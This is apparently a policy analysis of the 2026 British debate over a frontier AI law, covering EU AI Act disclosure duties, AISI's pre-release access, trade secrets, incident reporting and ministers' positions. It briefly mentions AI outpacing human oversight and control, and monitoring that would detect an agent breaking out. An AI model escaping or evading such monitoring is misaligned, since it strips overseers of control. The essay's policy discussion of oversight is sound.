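A developer chooses the training data, runs the first tests and sees the first failures, often months before release. In Recital 112 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators explain that early notification lets the AI Office prepare for a powerful model and start talking to its provider. They consider early notification especially important for models planned for open release, because a regulator can do little once people have downloaded them.

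Some important facts concern AI companies' internal work. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. AISI stressed its uncertainty but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). To judge how close that point is, a government would need to know how much of a company's research its models now do, and only the company has those records.

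Developers object that such records are trade secrets. A company that spent a year finding a better training method loses its advantage if a rival can read about it. This is a strong argument against publishing the records but a weaker one against sharing them with a regulator, because the law can bind the regulator's staff to secrecy. Officials can still leak documents or take jobs with competitors, so a regulator should ask only for what it will use.

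Secrecy can also hide weaknesses unrelated to any valuable method. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Readers of the redacted version cannot tell whether the missing passages contained secrets or criticism, but an official with the full text could.

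Relying on developers for facts can also lead to "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A House of Lords committee warned of regulatory capture in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Officials who learn about AI only from three or four companies may come to see the risks as those companies do. Disclosure alone does not prevent this, so a regulator also needs specialists who can run their own tests.

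### Harms to other people

A developer receives the income from a model but pays for only part of the damage it causes. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a company £10 million in lost sales and cut the chance of an attack on hospitals that does £20 billion of damage by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would prevent £20 million of expected damage, so it is worth doing. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, testing would save it only £2 million on average, and it would make more money by not testing.

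Disclosure can change that calculation only if somebody acts on the information. An insurer might charge more, a hospital might choose another supplier, or a court might treat the skipped test as negligence. If nobody reads the report, the company still saves £8 million by not testing.

If a report details how testers got past a model's safeguards, criminals could use it to do the same. Software companies have long faced this problem, so many security researchers tell the maker about a flaw privately and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can use the delay to fix the flaw. Waiting helps much less if people have already downloaded the model, because nobody can update all the copies.

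Sending details of a model's weak points only to a regulator avoids giving attackers a manual, but a file covering every frontier model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. A regulator that held such a file would need security comparable to the developers' own, which costs money and limits how many officials can read the file.

### Customers and copyright owners

The main reason for helping downstream developers, given in Recital 101 of the AI Act, is that they need to understand a model both to build it into a product and to meet their own legal duties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, raises a similar concern in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that powerful AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less able to spot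 a risk or prevent harm. It concluded that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

A duty to supply information would only partly achieve this. Suppose a British recruitment firm is offered contract terms that would make it liable for discrimination claims. If the law entitled it to the developer's bias test results, it could refuse the terms, ask for a lower price or add its own checks. But a small customer with no alternative supplier might sign even if the results were bad, and moving the liability would require a different law.

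Under Recital 107 of the EU AI Act, a public summary of training data should help copyright owners exercise and enforce their rights. In 2024, the Lords committee similarly recommended that the UK government empower rights-holders to check whether anyone has used their data without permission, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The committee added that ministers could not "sit on" their hands for a decade and hope that the courts would provide an answer. Getty's abandoned claim over training shows why a court case is a poor substitute for disclosure, since the evidence came out only after years of expensive litigation.

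A summary helps only if it is true, and most disclosures are not checked before readers see them. Much of what developers publish about the safety of closed models relies on tests by the developers themselves or by assessors they choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) claims that AI safety claims still rely entirely on such tests. That is an overstatement, because AISI chooses its own methods and tests some downloadable models without asking anyone's permission. An assessor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on developers.

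Checks can be useful without covering every claim. Suppose a developer makes 200 factual claims in a report and ten are false. An inspector who checks 20 claims at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false claim. If a single false claim can lead to a large fine, the developer has good reason to get all 200 right. The argument about unverified paperwork therefore supports giving an inspector access and a modest budget more than it supports dropping the paperwork.

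### Evidence the state can use

Learning about a model early can help a government even if the government has no power over the developer. If officials learn in March that a model due in April can exploit a certain kind of flaw, they have a month to look for that flaw in their own systems. In his October statement to Parliament, Narayan said that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but the rise makes advance warning more valuable.

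Biological weapons are a harder case, because government departments can't protect people from a pathogen the way they can patch software. If AISI found that a model gave a novice serious help with a pathogen, the effective response would be to stop or restrict the release. Without the power to do that, ministers would have to persuade the company to do it.

Narayan also told Parliament that reducing risk may increasingly depend on independent checks of developers' claims, and that the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help. For instance, a chip might keep a tamper-resistant record of how much training it had done, so that an inspector could verify a developer's compute figure without seeing its code. The government has not set out a duty on developers to accept such checks.

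### The argument over a British law, September to November 2026

Pressure for legislation grew quickly in September. Early in the month, peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports the response that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A UK kill switch could cut off a service in Britain without giving users a replacement.

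On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill covering the whole supply chain and a single regulator with enforcement powers. It found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms but nobody coordinated them. Its proposal goes well beyond frontier models because the committee was also concerned about facial recognition, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. A bill that broad could take years, and most of it would not address what a developer must disclose before release.

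Ministers did not rule out a law. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He sounded less open a few days later at the Labour Party conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

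According to Breese, John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, which a developer can avoid by buying licences. Narayan's argument has a larger weakness as a case against a safety law. Nearly all the frontier models British people use come from abroad, and a rule that discourages training in Britain does not make imported models safer.

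Burnham meanwhile promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to seek a new global code. The government added the clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It also plans to consult industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. This disagreement makes a bill harder to draft, and it is a good reason not to write a detailed list of banned abilities into statute. But it hardly justifies doing without information, which would settle some of the disagreement.

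### Ten gaps

The most detailed case for legislation so far is *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026. Byrne's committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. It praises AISI but concludes that a voluntary system cannot ensure that officials see new models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the state and a company disagree about safety. It argues that a government that answers to Parliament should decide how much risk society accepts.

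The committee identifies ten gaps in the British framework and recommends action on each. The right-hand column gives the nearest EU rule. Several of these rules are also incomplete.

| Gap in the UK | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harm or of risk thresholds | The Code names four compulsory risks, but each company sets its own thresholds |
| 2. No statutory power of access to models | The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 |
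| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | The Code requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| 4. Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | The Code covers security during development; the Act's reach over models that are never sold is disputed |
| 5. No proof of safety before release | Signatories must assess risk before release, but the AI Office does not approve the result |
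| 6. No compulsory incident reporting | Article 55, with deadlines in the Code |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Open models with systemic risk keep all their duties, but nobody can recall the copies |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Separate EU product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
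| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | The whistleblower directive has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |

The committee thinks no single measure would be enough and describes five approaches that might have to work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious. It is comparable to British workplace safety law, which requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable and leaves them to work out how. A similar duty for AI would not go out of date when a new kind of model appeared, but developers would learn what it required only through guidance and court cases.

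### Access, verification, safety evidence and the power to stop

Access comes first among these because a government cannot check claims about a closed model without testing it. AISI has had this problem since it began. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute could not get some developers' models to test before release, and called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused. The government could name them without a new law. Being named might embarrass a company that sells to hospitals and banks, but a company that gives its model away might be much less embarrassed.

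A statutory power could specify which version of a model AISI receives and how long it has to test it. In the earlier example, a London company offered AISI only a version with full safeguards, or the complete model a week before release. A law could require the company to provide a version without safeguards at least 30 days before release. The company would then have to finish the model a month before selling it, or repeat the process if it kept training. This delay is the main drawback of the proposal, especially because leading developers release several models a year.

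Verification requires more from a developer than access does. A tester can measure what a model does without learning whether the company keeps its promises. Somebody has to read the developer's records and question its staff to find out whether it tests at every stage of training, or whether its monitoring would detect an agent breaking out. Burnham has suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. This would produce better evidence, but experts who spend a year among a developer's employees may come to share their assumptions, so they would need to rotate.

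Requiring convincing safety evidence before release would put the burden of proof on the company. At present, AISI has to show that a model is dangerous, and if it runs out of time, the release goes ahead. Under the new requirement, the release would wait until the company produced the evidence. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so the rule would have to state how much evidence is enough. This is the same problem as the first gap, the missing thresholds.

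A power to stop releases raises the problem of false alarms. Suppose that, out of 200 models over several years, ten are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would flag nine dangerous models and 19 safe ones. About two-thirds of the models it stopped would be safe. A minister who could only ban or permit models would do a lot of needless damage. A short halt for further testing, with an appeal to a court, would delay each of the 19 safe models by a few weeks. The one dangerous model that the test missed would still reach the market.

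### The government's answer

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that it was time to draw "a line in the sand" and set out four principles:

- **Control:** people must be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers must be open about what they know of the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
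- **AI for good:** developers should aim for the widest benefit and keep powerful models out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne welcomed the principles as close to his committee's. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill. He said people at the leading developers, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed because AI was advancing so fast.

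Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British AI law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away". He worried mainly about what would happen if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (quoted in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, Constantin, 2026). He opposed a legal duty of independent testing before release because he thought it would be counter-productive, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. He argued that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

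Both men favour independent checks, but Reynolds objects to making them compulsory in one country. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, similarly called that week for testing before release to become the norm. But a norm has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, because the developers most likely to follow it are those that would have agreed to a test anyway.

The prime minister's AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs, reports directly to Burnham, so it could influence the decision. Narayan described its work to Parliament in October but did not say whether the taskforce favoured a law.

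### Would a law cost Britain access?

Reynolds's warning covers several different losses, which are not equally likely:

- **Products on general sale.** A company that earns £150 million a year in profit from British customers would be unlikely to leave in order to avoid £8 million in compliance costs. A small developer with few British customers might.
- **Models for selected organisations.** Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, at a time when Britain had no AI law to object to. But if a developer is choosing which countries to include, a strict testing rule is a reason to leave one out.
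- **AISI's tests.** Officials fear that a new regulator could cost AISI its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

The last of these losses would do harm quickly. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test within five hours. If it had needed to wait for public release to test them, it could not have warned anyone in time.

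Ministers could reduce this risk by keeping AISI separate from whoever enforces the law. In British aviation, one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines, so that crews have less reason to hide mistakes. Developers would know, however, that the separation was only partial for AI. If AISI found that a model could help to make a weapon, it could hardly keep the result from the regulator.

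American politics may matter more than the wording of any British bill. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The White House later reversed its request that developers withhold models from AISI, but the request showed that Washington can interrupt access even when Parliament has done nothing to provoke it. In July, before that request, MPs had cited American restrictions on Anthropic's models as a warning against relying on allies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. Supporters of a law can conclude that staying voluntary has not made the UK's access secure, while Reynolds can reply that a country this dependent should not add a second reason for a dispute.

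Experience elsewhere does not support the claim that no single government can act. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance worldwide. California has an advantage because many of the companies are based there. The EU lacks that advantage, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model up to May 2026.

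Neither example settles the question of compulsory state testing before release, because neither law requires it. The EU's record suggests that Britain could demand reports without losing access to models, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if AISI could delay a launch for a month. Britain's market is also far smaller than the EU's, so a developer would give up less by staying away.

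Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law and, for products on general sale, probably about the politics too.

### What Britain already gets from EU law

Britain gets some of the benefit of the EU's duties without a law of its own. Anyone in Britain can read the training data summaries that developers publish to comply with EU rules. If an outside evaluator working under the Code finds a flaw and the company retrains its model, British customers normally get the improved version, since few developers would maintain a less safe one for the UK. British companies that sell in the EU also have to follow the rules there.

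The confidential documents do not reach Britain in the same way. The Rotterdam company in the earlier example must send its biological test results to the AI Office but need not show them to AISI. If criminals used its model to attack a hospital in Lyon, the company would report the incident to the AI Office, but a British hospital running the same model might have to rely on news reports to learn of it.

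Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if it has an agreement with their country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article refers to "regulatory authorities", and AISI is not one, so Britain might have to route the documents through a body such as the ICO or give AISI a legal role it does not now have. Even with an agreement, the Commission would decide what to send and when. AISI and the AI Office belong to an international network of similar bodies, which helps them compare test methods, but this falls well short of exchanging a company's confidential results.

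A simpler solution would be for ministers to ask developers for a copy of every model report and incident report they file in Brussels, and to legislate if the companies refused. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what officials receive, and do not stop a company from sending its own report to a second government. Sending a copy would take trivial extra work, and a developer would find it hard to argue that a document it had already given to one regulator was too secret for another with equally good security.

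Copies would still leave Britain dependent on decisions made elsewhere. The AI Office could accept shorter reports, signatories could leave the Code, and the EU could amend the Act, all without a British vote. A developer that sold in Britain but avoided the EU would have no EU report to copy. AISI would receive the answers to the AI Office's questions but could not require answers to its own. If it thought the Rotterdam company's risk threshold was too high, it could tell the company and ministers, but only the Commission could take the matter further.

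### The case against following the EU

Critics of the EU's approach would oppose copying it in Britain even if compliance cost nothing. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models. They complained that the rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. Mistral signed the Code of Practice that same month, so it evidently did not object to every duty in the Code. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and British ministers can cite the delay as evidence that it legislated before it knew how companies were supposed to comply.

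Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, gave a related warning in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, that the EU's digital rules were numerous, inconsistent and hardest on small companies. A start-up may have to choose between hiring a lawyer and hiring an engineer, while a large American developer can hire more lawyers. This criticism applies less to the duties on frontier models, which cover only companies that can afford enormous training runs, than to the ordinary documentation duties, which begin at a hundredth of that compute.

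Smith objects to Britain following suit. She points out that it has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, which it also needs for finding security flaws before attackers do. She accepts that AI carries real risks, but argues that ministers sought broad powers over foreign developers in the Cyber Bill with very little parliamentary scrutiny. Her complaint about scrutiny is a good argument for a separate AI bill, which MPs could debate line by line, though she does not ask for one. Her argument about dependence is harder to answer, because Britain could lose access to foreign models by regulating them, a risk that a country building its own frontier models does not face.

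Some critics think that detailed law goes out of date too quickly for this technology. The EU chose its compute threshold before developers relied so heavily on letting models reason at length. The Commission can update the threshold itself, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to any change in the Act's duties. AISI can change its tests in a week. Byrne's committee accepts part of this argument, since it wants more flexible regulation. The UK Parliament could put the duty to disclose in a statute and leave the list of documents to a regulator, much as the EU left the detail to its Code. But companies and MPs would then not know in advance what they were agreeing to.

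Other critics think the EU asks for too little. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". His committee is mainly concerned with the people affected by AI decisions, who get very little from the duties on models. A job applicant rejected by the Lyon company's tool cannot read the model's technical file or the risk assessment that its developer sent to Brussels. A rejected applicant in Leeds would be in the same position even if the UK copied the EU's model rules exactly.
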